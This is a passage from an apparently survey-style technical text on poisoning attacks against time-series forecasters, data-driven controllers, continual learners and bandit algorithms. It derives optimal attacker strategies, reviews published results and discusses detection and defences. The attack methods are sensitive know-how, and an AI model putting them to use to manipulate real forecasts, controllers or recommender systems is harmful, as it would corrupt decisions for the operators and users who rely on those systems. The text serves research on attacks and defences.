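If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. For later days, the forecaster uses its own forecasts in place of observed values. Thursday's forecast is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1, and Friday's is 0.5 × (−1) − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.74.

Published forecasts can reveal the model. Someone who sees these three numbers and knows Tuesday's value and the number of lags can solve two equations for the two coefficients exactly.

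### Altering the past to change the forecast

Suppose an attacker can misreport Monday's and Tuesday's values, as a company does when it falsifies its accounts. Every step of the forecast is a weighted sum, so the forecasts respond linearly to the attacker's changes.

| Forecast for | Clean value | Effect of adding 1 to Monday | Effect of adding 1 to Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 0.4 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
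| Thursday | −1 | −0.3 | −0.35 |
| Friday | −0.74 | +0.21 | −0.475 |

Let the attacker want a Friday forecast of 0 and not care about the other days. If it adds a to Monday's value and b to Tuesday's, it has to minimise

λ(−0.74 + 0.21a − 0.475b)² + a² + b²

With λ = 10, the minimum is at a = 0.42 and b = −0.95, which moves the forecast to −0.20. As with the averaging learner, the attacker stops short of the target.

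The general solution has the same form. Write f for the list of clean forecasts, t for the list of targets, δ for the list of changes, and M for the table of effects, so that the altered forecasts are f + Mδ. The best attack is then

δ = (MᵀM + I/λ)⁻¹ Mᵀ(t − f)

where I is the identity matrix. Alfeld and colleagues also allow a different weight for each day's forecast and a different price for each change.

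With hard limits on the attacker's changes, no single formula gives the best attack. The problem is then a quadratic program, which minimises a bowl-shaped function subject to linear limits, and standard software finds its true optimum. If the attacker may change each value by at most 0.5, its best attack adds 0.5 to Monday and subtracts 0.5 from Tuesday, which brings Friday's forecast to −0.40. Some attackers can only increase values, such as one who sends fake visits to a website. Under that restriction, the example attacker's best attack only adds 0.5 to Monday, which raises the forecast to just −0.64.

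Some sequences of forecasts are impossible for any attacker to produce. When the forecaster uses two lags, its first two forecasts determine the third. For example, after predicting 1 and 10, it must predict 4.4, so it can never predict 1, 10 and 10.

Alfeld and colleagues tested the attack on 2014 US natural gas prices, using a five-lag model to forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted the forecast to spike by 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted it to dip by the same amount on those days. Both could only raise past values, by at most 0.1 in total. The first attacker came close to the best forecast the model could produce for its target. The second largely achieved the later dip but fell short on the earlier one because it could not lower any past value.

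They also tested a greedy attack that adjusts one past value at a time, starting with the latest, and never revisits a value. Against 1,000 random five-lag models, it did only slightly better than the best of 100 random attacks, and the optimal attack clearly beat both. On the gas prices, the greedy attack came much closer to the optimum, especially under tight limits.

### What changes when the model is refitted

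The attack above changes the forecast but not the coefficients, and its effect is temporary. By Thursday evening, the two-lag model is using Wednesday's and Thursday's values, so the false reports no longer affect its forecasts. The same holds for a large pretrained forecaster that an operator uses without further training, since altered inputs can change its predictions but not its parameters.

If the operator refits the model, the false values become training data. Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, point out that each value then serves as both a target and an input. To fit a two-lag model, the learner cuts the series into rows, each with a target and the two values before it. A value in the middle of the series therefore appears in three rows, once as the target and twice as an input.

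This makes the fitted coefficients respond nonlinearly. Take a one-lag model, xₜ = φxₜ₋₁, and the series 4, 2, 1. Least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, gives

φ = (4×2 + 2×1) / (4² + 2²) = 0.5

If the attacker raises the middle value from 2 to 4, φ rises to 0.625. Raising it further lowers φ, which is back to 0.5 when the value reaches 8. This happens because the fit uses the middle value both as a target, where a larger value suggests slower decay, and as an input, where it makes the drop to the final 1 look steeper.

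The attacker's problem is now bilevel, as in one-shot poisoning generally. Alfeld and colleagues compute how the fitted coefficients change with each entry in the rows and how each entry changes with the original series, then multiply these derivatives. The attacker takes a small step along the resulting gradient, moves back to the nearest permitted series if the step broke a limit, refits the model and repeats.

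Their tests used series of 100 values and seven-lag models, and capped the square root of the sum of the attacker's squared changes. For the nearest targets, at a distance of 1.294 from the clean model, they report that a budget of 0.25 moved the model by 0.911. They got that figure by subtracting the attacker's loss, 0.393, from the distance, but the loss is half the squared distance. The remaining distance was therefore about 0.89, and the model had moved only about 0.4 closer. Even this looks too large, because doubling the budget brought the model only another 0.03 closer. Comparing budgets is more informative. A budget eight times as large reduced the remaining distance from 0.89 to 0.77.

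The overlap between rows matters even more for neural forecasters, which usually train on long sliding windows. Suppose a network reads 512 values and predicts the next 96. If the window moves one value at a time, each value appears in 608 windows. An attacker who alters one value in every thousand affects 61% of the training windows, so the share of data altered means little unless we know whether it is a share of values or of windows.

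The overlap also helps the defender. In the two-lag example, adding 1 to a single value raises that day's forecast error by 1 and changes the next two errors by −0.5 and +0.6. A defender who knows the model can look for this pattern.

### Acting while the series unfolds

The attackers so far see the whole record before changing it. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, study one who has to act as each value arrives. Their attacker also changes the quantity itself, for example by buying or selling to move a price:

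xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …) + uₜ + noise

Here f is the natural behaviour of the series and uₜ is the attacker's push. The records stay accurate, so an audit would find nothing false. Each push also affects later values of the series through f. The forecaster uses its own fixed model, which may differ from f. The attacker tries to minimize the squared gap between each forecast and its target, plus c times the squared push.

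When f is linear, the best policy comes from the linear-quadratic regulator, one of the basic results of control theory. The state s is a list of the recent values plus a constant 1, and it changes according to s′ = As + B(u + noise). The solution works backwards from the end:

1. After the last forecast, the future cost is zero.
2. Suppose that the lowest future cost from the next step onwards is a quadratic function of the state, s′ᵀPs′ + qᵀs′ plus a constant. The next state is linear in u, so the total cost of a push is a quadratic function of u, with its minimum at

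   u = −(Bᵀq + 2BᵀPAs) / (2(c + BᵀPB))

3. Substituting this push back into the cost gives another quadratic function of the current state, so the same calculation works one step earlier.

The attacker can therefore compute P and q for every step before the attack begins, and during the attack only has to insert the current state into the formula. The noise adds a constant to the cost and doesn't change the policy, so the attacker doesn't need to know how noisy the series is. The best policy for the averaging learner is also a linear-quadratic regulator.

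Chen and Zhu use model predictive control for nonlinear series. To make each plan, they set the noise to zero, then repeatedly linearize f around the current plan and solve the resulting linear-quadratic problem until the plan stops changing.

### What the forecaster would notice

In Chen and Zhu's first example, the series follows xₜ₊₁ = 1 + 0.5xₜ + uₜ, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the forecaster predicts 0.9 + 0.6xₜ. Without an attack, the series settles at 2 and the forecast at 2.1. The attacker wants a forecast of 1, and c is 0.09.

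If this attack ran for a long time, the best steady push would be −0.86. It would lower the forecast to 1.06 but the series to 0.27. The forecaster would be wrong by about 0.79 at every step, nearly eight times the standard deviation of the noise, so a simple check of its errors would reveal that something had changed.

Refitting would remove this warning, because a forecaster that keeps refitting under a steady push learns the altered behaviour of the series and predicts it correctly. In this example, refitting also reduces the push the attacker needs. Moving the fixed forecaster exactly to 1 takes a push of −0.92, but with refitting the attacker only has to hold the series itself at 1, which takes −0.5. The operator might still notice the change in the series, but would have to distinguish it from natural drift.

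### The gap to greedy attacks

Chen and Zhu compare planned attacks with a greedy attacker who considers only the cost of the current push and its effect on the next forecast. The costs below are averages over 50 runs.

| Series | No attack | Greedy | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, three lags | 133.9 | 1,492 | 11.5 |
| US economic growth, nonlinear (× 10⁻⁴) | 6.87 | 3.23 | 3.03 |

In the first test, the greedy attacker did 11 times worse than if it had done nothing. The forecaster's model explains why. It predicts

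0.41xₜ − 0.29xₜ₋₁ − 0.68xₜ₋₂

The attacker can influence only the latest value, which has a smaller coefficient than the oldest, so correcting the next forecast requires a large push. Two steps later, the pushed value has the largest coefficient, and the attacker needs another large push to cancel its effect. With the paper's settings, these corrections make the series grow by about 22% per step. The planned attack avoids this growth by taking the later effects into account.

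In the growth test, the greedy attack achieved 95% of the planned attack's improvement. Planning matters less there because the forecaster gives most weight to the latest value. The simulated series came from a model fitted to quarterly US output from 1947 to 1991. In one run, the planned attack shifted growth by 5.9 percentage points in a single quarter, although the model's random variation has a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.3 points. The test compares planning methods on a realistic series, but nobody could carry out such an attack.

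Chen and Zhu also test an attacker who knows neither f nor the forecaster's model. This attacker watches for 17 steps, fits a linear model to each, and then attacks, refitting both models at every step. On a nonlinear series of 50 steps, its average cost was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker with full knowledge starting at the same time. In the run they show, the series behaved erratically for about five steps after the attack began, and the forecasts then quickly reached the target. Those erratic steps would give a defender a chance to notice the attack.

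### Controllers fitted to poisoned records

A controller is a policy that keeps a machine or process in a desired state. Engineers often design one from a mathematical model of the system, but they can also compute it directly from recorded inputs and outputs, which is called data-driven control. A small error in such a controller can make the system unstable. Suppose a system follows x ← 1.2x + u, so that a deviation x grows by 20% per step when the control input u is zero. The controller u = −0.5x makes deviations shrink by 30% per step. If poisoned data lead the engineer to u = −0.1x instead, deviations grow by 10% per step.

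In *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods (Extended version)*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) attack a method that chooses a controller's parameters by least squares. The engineer specifies how the controlled system should behave and computes the error signal the controller would have received if such a system had produced the recorded outputs. The engineer then fits a controller that would have responded to that signal with the recorded inputs. The poisoning is one-shot, and the attacker aims to maximise the fitted controller's error on the clean records.

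The simulation used a flexible mechanical transmission, 512 recorded steps and a controller with six parameters. In one version, the recorded input was a short pulse, and in the other it was random noise, which reveals more about the system. The table shows how often the poisoned controller made the system unstable, with the size of each change given as a percentage of the size of the recorded signal.

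| Change to inputs | Change to outputs | Unstable, pulse input | Unstable, random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.8% | 75% |
| 20% | 1% | 47% | 0% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 1.6% | 89% |

Random changes of 20% to the inputs had little effect on performance, so the damage depends on designing the changes carefully. Changing only the outputs almost never caused instability, which suggests that engineers should protect the record of inputs above all. With the pulse, a larger change to the outputs made instability rarer, probably because the attacker was maximising the fitting error rather than instability.

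The result for random inputs is surprising because Russo and Proutiere's theory suggests that more informative records are harder to poison. One possible reason is that the limits on the attack are percentages, so the attacker could change the random input about seven times as much as the pulse in absolute terms.

The theory's bound on how far an attack can move the controller's parameters also has a gap. The proof is sound if the attacker alters only the inputs, but for outputs it wrongly assumes that the changes cannot make the records less informative. For example, a single record might have an input and output of 1, with the fitted parameter equal to the input divided by the output. Lowering the output to 0.1 moves the parameter from 1 to 10, which is ten times the change that the bound allows.

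Russo and Proutiere also attacked a newer method on a simulated chemical reactor. Collecting 50 records instead of 15 made the controller easier to destabilise. The attacker could change every record by up to a fixed amount, so more records also gave the attacker more to alter.

### Altering live measurements

In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) alter the measurements a controller receives while it runs. The controller predicts the system's future by combining stretches of recorded behaviour that match its last six measurements, then chooses the inputs with the best predicted result. As in the attack on a fixed forecaster, the false measurements change the plan but not the recorded data it is based on. They stop affecting new plans once they are more than six steps old, although the system may be off course by then.

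Finding the best false measurements exactly is another bilevel problem. Yu and colleagues instead calculate how the chosen inputs respond to a small change in the measurements, then alter the measurements to move the inputs in the direction the attacker wants. This attack is greedy because it optimises against one plan at a time.

Yu and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, that had to fly in a circle. The attack caused more than ten times the tracking error of random noise of the same size. A system of two masses joined by springs was less sensitive. The attacker knew all the controller's settings, so the results show the worst case under this approximation. Yu and colleagues suggest using such attacks to test settings before an engineer relies on them.

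### Leading a learner to a chosen policy

An attacker can also mislead a controller without falsifying any records, by acting on the system while the learner gathers data. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control*, Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2025) mainly study this kind of deception as a defence. While an intruder learns how best to disrupt a system, the defender adds an input proportional to the system's state so that the intruder learns a milder attack. The paper also describes the reverse case, in which an attacker misleads a defender who is learning to control the system.

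The reverse case is easy to work out for a system with one state variable. Let x change at the rate sx + u, where s is the system's own growth rate, and let the learner look for the controller that minimises the total of x² + u² over time. The linear-quadratic regulator gives

u = −(s + √(s² + 1)) x

With s = 1, the right controller is u = −2.41x. Suppose that during learning the attacker secretly adds an input of −2x. The system then behaves as if s were −1, so the learner arrives at u = −0.41x. In both cases x decays at the rate √2, so the learner cannot detect the attack from how fast the system recovers. But when the attacker stops, x grows at the rate 1 − 0.41 = 0.59 and doubles about every 1.2 units of time.

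The result holds for any learning algorithm that finds the best controller for the system it observes. The attacker must know the system's dynamics and the learner's objective, and be able to act on the system directly. Choosing the deceptive input is harder when the system has many state variables. Fotiadis and colleagues choose it by minimising the distance between the learned controller and the attacker's target, plus a penalty on the size of the input, using a method that amounts to gradient descent. In the reverse case, the problem always has a solution if the attacker can push the system only in directions that the defender's own inputs can also reach.

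The deception lasts only if the learner stops updating. A controller that kept updating after the attack ended would observe the true dynamics again and could correct itself, unless the system had already failed.

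## Making continual learners forget

A learner that keeps updating can often recover from an attack, because clean data of the same kind keep arriving. A continual learner may be unable to recover, because it learns a series of different tasks, such as recognising one group of objects and then another, and most data for the old tasks are gone before a new one begins.

Continual learners have trouble keeping old skills even without an attacker. Suppose a model has two weights, an old task requires w₁ = 1, and a new task requires w₁ + w₂ = 3. Starting from (1, 0), gradient descent on the new task moves both weights equally and ends at (2, 1). The model now solves the new task but no longer solves the old one, although (1, 2) would have solved both. Researchers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

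### Three protections and their weak points

One protection is a penalty on changing the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimises

loss on the new task + ½ Σ Hᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the weight's value after the previous task, and Hᵢ is large for important weights. EWC estimates importance from the squared gradient of the loss. In the example, a penalty on w₁ alone leads the learner to (1, 2).

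A penalty slows an attacker but doesn't stop it. Suppose w₁ starts at 1 with H₁ = 9, and poisoned data for the new task fit best at w₁ = 3. With a squared loss, w₁ settles at (3 + 9×1)/10 = 1.2. The penalty then pulls toward 1.2 instead of 1, so if the next task contains the same poison, w₁ moves to 1.38. This is the same update as the averaging learner's, with a step size of 1/(1+H₁) = 0.1, so repeated poison gradually moves w₁ toward 3.

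Another protection is replay, which mixes old examples into the training data for new tasks. Correct old examples counteract poison, but poisoned examples that enter the memory return with every later task. Some learners replay images from a generative model instead of storing real ones, which creates another weakness. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by Kang and colleagues that uses a label-changing pattern the generator cannot reproduce. The harm appears only when the learner later replays images without the pattern.

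Other learners give each task separate parameters. Later data cannot overwrite those parameters, but it could still damage any layers the tasks share. None of the attack studies discussed here tests this type of learner.

### Forgetting as a control problem

In control terms, the state is the model's weights plus anything the learner keeps from earlier tasks, such as importance values or stored examples. The input is the data for a later task, and the dynamics are the training run on that task. The attacker wants a high loss on an earlier task. Each step is a whole training run, so finding the best input is a bilevel problem, as in one-shot poisoning.

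As in accumulative poisoning, a gradient step on new data raises the loss on old data if the two gradients point in opposing directions. Training on an old example with the wrong label has this effect directly. With the spam filter's logistic loss, flipping a label reverses the gradient and, if the model was confident of the right label, makes it much larger. When a learner trains on all tasks together, many correct old examples counteract the flipped ones, but a continual learner may have only its penalty to do so.

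### False memories

The first attacks planted backdoors. In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) trained a network with EWC on five tasks made from images of handwritten digits. In one version, each later task shuffled the pixels in its own fixed order. The attacker added a small grey square to 1% of the training images in later tasks and gave them a wrong label, then put the same square on test images from the first task.

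When the attacker poisoned all four later tasks and marked half the test images, accuracy on the first task fell from 98% to 69%, which implies about 39% on the marked images. Poisoning only the last task left accuracy on marked images at about 85%. In another version, where each task was to tell two digits apart, poisoning one task was enough to reduce accuracy on marked images to about 54%, close to guessing.

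This is forgetting only in a loose sense, because the model still classified at least 96% of unmarked first-task images correctly. Umer and colleagues also argue that EWC preserves the false memory along with the true ones. The penalty should do this, but their tests don't show it, because the attacker poisoned the last task in every scenario. Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, extended the attack to generative replay, harder image datasets and a mark that people cannot see.

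### Erasing an old task

*PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) caused errors on ordinary, unmarked images. Its attacks targeted the first of five tasks by poisoning the last two. The simpler attack inserted first-task images with wrong labels. The clean-label attack altered images from the new tasks until their gradients resembled those of the mislabelled old ones. The table gives accuracy on the first task when 5% of the training data in the last two tasks was poisoned.

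| Protection and data | No attack | Clean-label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated digits | 63.2% | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| Generative replay, rotated digits | 93.3% | 83.4% | 16.5% |
| Generative replay, pairs of digits | 87.1% | 65.7% | 4.3% |
| Generative replay, house numbers | 71.0% | 59.8% | 14.7% |

The clean-label attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs by only about 3 points, but its images are harder to detect than mislabelled images. In a test on rotated 0s and 1s, outlier filters caught up to 98% of the mislabelled images and at most about 18% of the clean-label ones.

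Both attacks need data from the old task, but *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) removes that requirement. The attacker has the trained model and the next task's data. The attacker first reconstructs rough images of the old classes by searching for inputs that the model confidently assigns to each class, then alters the new images so that a simulated training step on them raises the loss on the reconstructions. The simulation leaves out the learner's penalty, which the attacker doesn't know. The reconstructions worked about as well as real old data.

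Abbasi and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks and poisoned all of the last one. They measured how far the learner's accuracy on each earlier task had fallen since it first learned that task. The results below are for EWC, with pixel values changed by up to 0.3 of their range.

| Last task's data | Average loss on earlier tasks | Accuracy on last task |
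|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.2 points | 68.3% |
| Random noise | 12.2 points | 57.5% |
| Attack that ignores the last task's accuracy | 29.1 points | 25.5% |
| Attack that tries to preserve it | 24.7 points | 42.2% |

Even the more careful attack lowered accuracy on the newest task by 26 points, although operators may not know what accuracy to expect on a task they have never seen. With changes of up to 0.1, the stronger attack lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by 12.6 points. For two of the five learners tested on this dataset, the careful attack caused more forgetting than the one that aimed only at forgetting, which suggests that the one-step simulation is far from finding the best attack. A stronger EWC penalty weakened the attack slightly, but it significantly reduced the learner's overall performance.

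### Poisoning one task without seeing the model

Pawlak and colleagues study a much weaker attacker, who controls the data for one task and sees neither the model nor any other task. An outside data supplier might be in this position. The attacker has nothing to optimise against, so it uses standard image corruptions, including blur, noise, reduced contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. It leaves the labels correct.

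The learners store no old examples and must choose among all the classes seen so far without knowing which task an image comes from. In one test, they learned CIFAR-10's ten classes two at a time, and the attacker blurred images in the third task. One learner, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights. The table gives accuracy after the last task, with a model trained on all ten classes at once for comparison.

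| Training | Blurred classes | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | None | 93.6% | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| All at once | One | 46.2% | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| LwF | None | 50.2% | 62.3% | 63.9% |
| LwF | One | 41.9% | 43.8% | 50.2% |
| LwF | Both | 39.9% | 59.1% | 65.4% |

Blurring one class did far more harm to the other tasks than blurring both. If only one class is blurred, the learner can tell the two apart by sharpness without learning what the objects look like. The test images are all sharp, so the learner almost never predicts the blurred class.

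The results for EWC were mixed, partly because it had little accuracy to lose, finishing at 18% on CIFAR-10 even without an attack. For LwF, a stronger penalty reduced the harm to later tasks but increased the loss on earlier ones from 3.1 to 7.1 points. Without an attack, the stronger penalty also preserves more accuracy on the old tasks, so the attack has more to destroy.

The attacker needs nearly complete control of the classes it corrupts. On CIFAR-100, corrupting 80% of the images in half of a task's classes did much less harm than corrupting all the images in those classes. Storing 2,000 old examples for replay removed the harm to other tasks. That test favours the defender, since the attacker poisoned only one task and all the examples stored before that task were clean.

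Validation accuracy gives little warning, because operators normally take the validation images from the same poisoned data. Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence with three steps:

1. Save the model before each task.
2. After training, run the task's images through the old and new models and compare the average activations in each layer. The differences add up faster across layers if the task is poisoned.
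3. If they add up faster than they did for an early task assumed to be clean, restore the saved model and skip the task.

With the best threshold, this test detected 85% of tasks in which the attacker had corrupted every class and 70% of tasks in which the attacker had corrupted half the classes. It raised false alarms on about 2% of clean tasks. These rates are uncertain because the samples were small. The published rates are consistent with 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, although Pawlak and colleagues report that 8% of tasks were poisoned.

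### Which attacks a penalty can survive

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* treats the contest between learner and attacker as a zero-sum game. At each task, the learner chooses the penalty H, and the attacker chooses changes to the data whose average squared size is at most M. The attacker tries to maximise how much the model's loss exceeds that of the best possible model, and the learner tries to minimise it.

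An attack on T tasks is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if it stays fixed. It is bounded if M grows more slowly than T, and unbounded otherwise. It is shifted if the changes have a non-zero mean, and non-shifted if they are zero-mean noise.

| Frequency | Size | Type | Does the excess loss shrink to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee possible |
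| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, if the learner rejects suspicious tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes |

The proof of the negative results uses the averaging learner with step size 1/(1+H). If the attacker shifts every task by Δ, a learner that eventually loses its initial error settles at an error of Δ. A learner that updates too little to reach Δ also keeps part of its initial error. An attack on a steady 5% of tasks also counts as frequent, but if the learner weights all tasks equally, the resulting error is only 0.05Δ, which may be harmless.

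For zero-mean noise, the weights of the T tasks in the final model add up to 1, so their squares add up to at least 1/T. The noise therefore adds at least M/T to the expected squared error, so the error cannot vanish if M grows as fast as T.

When attacks are infrequent, the learner has to decide which tasks to reject. A large update does not reliably indicate poisoning, because a clean task that corrects a poisoned model also causes one. The proposed test therefore combines the last two updates to cancel the influence of everything before them. For the averaging learner, the result is the difference between the two tasks' data. If the test result is too large, the learner discards both tasks. With K poisoned tasks in a sequence of T tasks, the stated limit on the remaining error scales as K²/T, so twice as many poisoned tasks require a sequence four times as long for the same guarantee.

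The published procedure has a gap even in this simple case. Suppose the attacker shifts three tasks in a row by the same large amount. The learner rejects the first, has nothing to compare the second with, and accepts the third because it matches the second. The next clean task triggers another rejection, which removes the third poisoned task but leaves the second in the model. A large enough shift can then exceed the stated limit.

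When the noise is frequent and bounded, the learner adjusts its penalty so that the attacker gains nothing by concentrating the noise on the model's most sensitive direction. This gives a lower error than an EWC-style penalty.

The positive results assume linear regression, poisoned labels with clean features, and one true model shared by all tasks. Under the last assumption, unpoisoned tasks never conflict, so the theory explains lasting bias better than it explains forgetting. The result for frequent noise also assumes that all tasks vary along the same directions and that the vulnerable directions stay the same.

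The experimental tasks were random subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with all classes mixed, so they also conflicted little. The learner detected all ten poisoned tasks among the 100, but the CIFAR-100 attack crudely shifted every feature by 10 and was not designed to stay below the alarm threshold. A replay learner withstood the ten poisoned tasks better than EWC, but did worse than EWC when the attacker could add noise to every task. The study's explanation for the worse result is that the replay learner has no penalty, though poisoned examples in its memory may also have contributed.

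## Reward poisoning of bandit algorithms

Like a continual learner, a bandit algorithm may be unable to recover from an attack, but the reason is that its own choices determine what data it receives. At each step it tries one option, called an arm, and receives a reward only for that arm. If an attacker makes a good arm look bad, the learner mostly stops trying it and so collects little of the data that would correct the mistake.

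### Arms, rewards and regret

In a stochastic bandit problem, each of K arms gives random rewards with an unknown mean, and a learner pulls one arm per round. A news site, for example, might choose one of K articles for each visitor and count a click as a reward of 1. The learner's regret after T rounds is T times the best arm's mean, minus the sum of the means of the arms it pulled.

Two common rules both start by pulling every arm once:

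- Under ε-greedy, the learner picks a random arm with probability εₜ, which is called exploration. Otherwise it pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. Typically εₜ shrinks in proportion to 1/t.
- Under the upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB), the learner pulls the arm with the highest score, which is the arm's average reward plus a bonus of 3σ√(log t / N). Here N is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm, σ measures the noise in the rewards, and log is the natural logarithm. The bonus favours arms that the learner has rarely tried.

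With suitable settings, the regret of both rules grows in proportion to log T, so they pull inferior arms only about log T times.

### Reward manipulation as control

Zhu writes the attacker's task as a control problem. The state consists of every arm's pull count and average reward, together with the arm the learner has just chosen. The input u is the amount the attacker adds to the reward before the learner sees it. The dynamics are the update of that arm's average and the learner's next choice. The running cost is

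u² + λ × (1 if the learner pulled an arm other than the target, otherwise 0)

Each average behaves like the averaging learner with a step size of 1/N, so the first few rewards move it most. But in a bandit algorithm, the state also determines which average receives the next data point.

The main attacks on bandits are hand-designed policies rather than numerical solutions to this problem. Most measure effort by the size of each change, |u|, instead of its square.

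### Lowering the other arms

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proposed the first attacks on ε-greedy and UCB that don't require knowing the arms' mean rewards. The attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and the true reward, and can lower that reward before the learner receives it. It never changes the target arm's rewards.

Against ε-greedy, the attacker makes the smallest cut that leaves the pulled arm's average at least 2β below the target's. Here β is a margin of error for the target's average, and it shrinks as the learner pulls the target more often. The total cost stays small for the following reasons:

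1. The target's average may be too high by β now and too low by β later. A gap of 2β therefore keeps the target ahead, with high probability.
2. The learner then pulls the target in every round in which it doesn't explore.
3. If εₜ is proportional to 1/t, the expected number of exploration rounds is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which grows like log T.
4. The attacker pays only when exploration lands on another arm. The average cut is then roughly the amount by which that arm is better than the target, plus a margin.

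The total change is therefore of order log T, while the learner pulls the target in all but about log T rounds.

The same argument covers other learners if the attacker knows the arms' mean rewards. The attacker can lower the rewards of all arms except the target by a fixed amount, so that the target becomes the best arm. A learner with logarithmic regret will then pull the other arms only about log T times in T rounds. The attacker changes rewards only on those pulls, so the total change it has to make is smaller when the learner is better at avoiding inferior arms.

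### A two-arm example

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 and arm B, the target, gives 0, with no noise. To keep A's average reward at −0.1, the attacker must lower the reward by 1.1 on each pull of A. If εₜ = 1/t, the learner pulls A once at the start and in half of the exploration rounds.

| Rounds | Expected pulls of A | Cost of lowering A | Cost of raising B instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 5.7 | about 11,000 |
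| 100,000 | 6.3 | 6.9 | about 110,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 8.2 | about 1,100,000 |

Raising B's rewards requires a large total change because the attacker has to alter the reward every time the learner pulls B, and a successful attack makes the learner pull B almost always.

The attacker needs to make only a small total change to the rewards because the learner rarely explores. If the learner explored in a constant 10% of rounds, it would pull A about 5,000 times in 100,000 rounds, and the attacker would have to change the rewards by a total of about 5,500. But without an attacker, the same learner would waste about 5,000 rounds on B.

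In a simulation by Jun and colleagues, the better arm's mean reward was 0.1 higher than the worse arm's, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, ε-greedy pulled the worse arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without one. In a test of UCB over 10 million rounds, the learner pulled the worse arm in all but two rounds under attack and in only 156 rounds without one.

### How little an attack can cost

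UCB explores by adding a bonus to each arm's average reward, and the attacker can cancel this bonus in advance. With σ = 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, the bonus for an arm pulled once is at most 0.3 × √11.5 = 1.02. If the attacker cuts A's first reward by slightly more than 2.02, A's score stays below zero for the whole run. If the attacker only keeps A's average at −0.1, the learner pulls A about 104 times before the bonus is small enough, and the attacker has to cut A's rewards by about 114 in total.

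Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, explains why one large cut is best. If arm A is better than the target by Δ and the learner pulls it n times, the attacker needs a total cut of about

nΔ + 3σ√(n log T)

This is smallest at n = 1, where it grows only with √log T. An attacker who doesn't know T can use a margin that grows by 10% with each pull of the arm. The learner then pulls that arm at most 13 times in 100,000 rounds and 17 times in 10 billion.

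Zuo also proves that any successful attack on UCB must change the rewards by a total of at least order √log T, which nearly matches the total for this attack. Against ε-greedy, the minimum is of order Δ log T, because the attacker cannot prevent random exploration. In the long run, attacking UCB therefore requires less total change to the rewards.

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed an attack that doesn't require knowing the learner's algorithm. The attacker estimates how much better each arm is than the target arm, adds a margin of error, and cuts that arm's rewards by the total. They prove that the total change to the rewards is at most of order log T against any learner with logarithmic regret. In their simulations, this change was slightly larger than with Jun and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy and much larger than with Jun and colleagues'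 attack on UCB. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends the idea to learners designed for rewards that need not follow fixed distributions. It proves a lower bound on the total change required when the attacker doesn't know the algorithm, and gives an attack that matches the bound.

Large early cuts may be easy to spot, however. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a test that puts a margin of error around an arm's average after every pull and raises an alarm if the ranges have no value in common. In the two-arm example with σ = 0.1 and a 5% limit on false alarms, a first reward of 1 gives a range of 0.69 to 1.31. If the attacker then lowers the average over two pulls to −0.1, the new range is −0.35 to 0.15, which doesn't overlap the first, so the test raises an alarm.

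The attacker could avoid this jump by lowering A's rewards from the first pull. But if the learner pulls A before B, the attacker doesn't yet know how far to lower them. This may be why, for UCB and ε-greedy, the success of a hidden attack depends partly on the first reward the learner receives. If rewards have a known minimum, the attacker could report that minimum every time.

### Who can edit every reward

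These attacks require access to every reward, or at least to every reward from arms other than the target. Jun and colleagues point to large systems in which separate components choose the arm, collect the reward and update the policy. An intruder could alter rewards when the system matches them with the chosen arms or sends them to the component that updates the policy. A dishonest company that counts clicks for all the adverts on a site would have similar access, but an ordinary user would not.

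If the learner updates only once a day, the attacker can edit the stored rewards overnight. The edits only have to make the learner choose the target arm in the next round. Liu and Shroff find the smallest such edits by solving a quadratic program for ε-greedy and UCB, and a related convex problem for Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible value for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest value. In simulations with five arms and 1,000 stored rewards, the size of the edits relative to the rewards was below 10% for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

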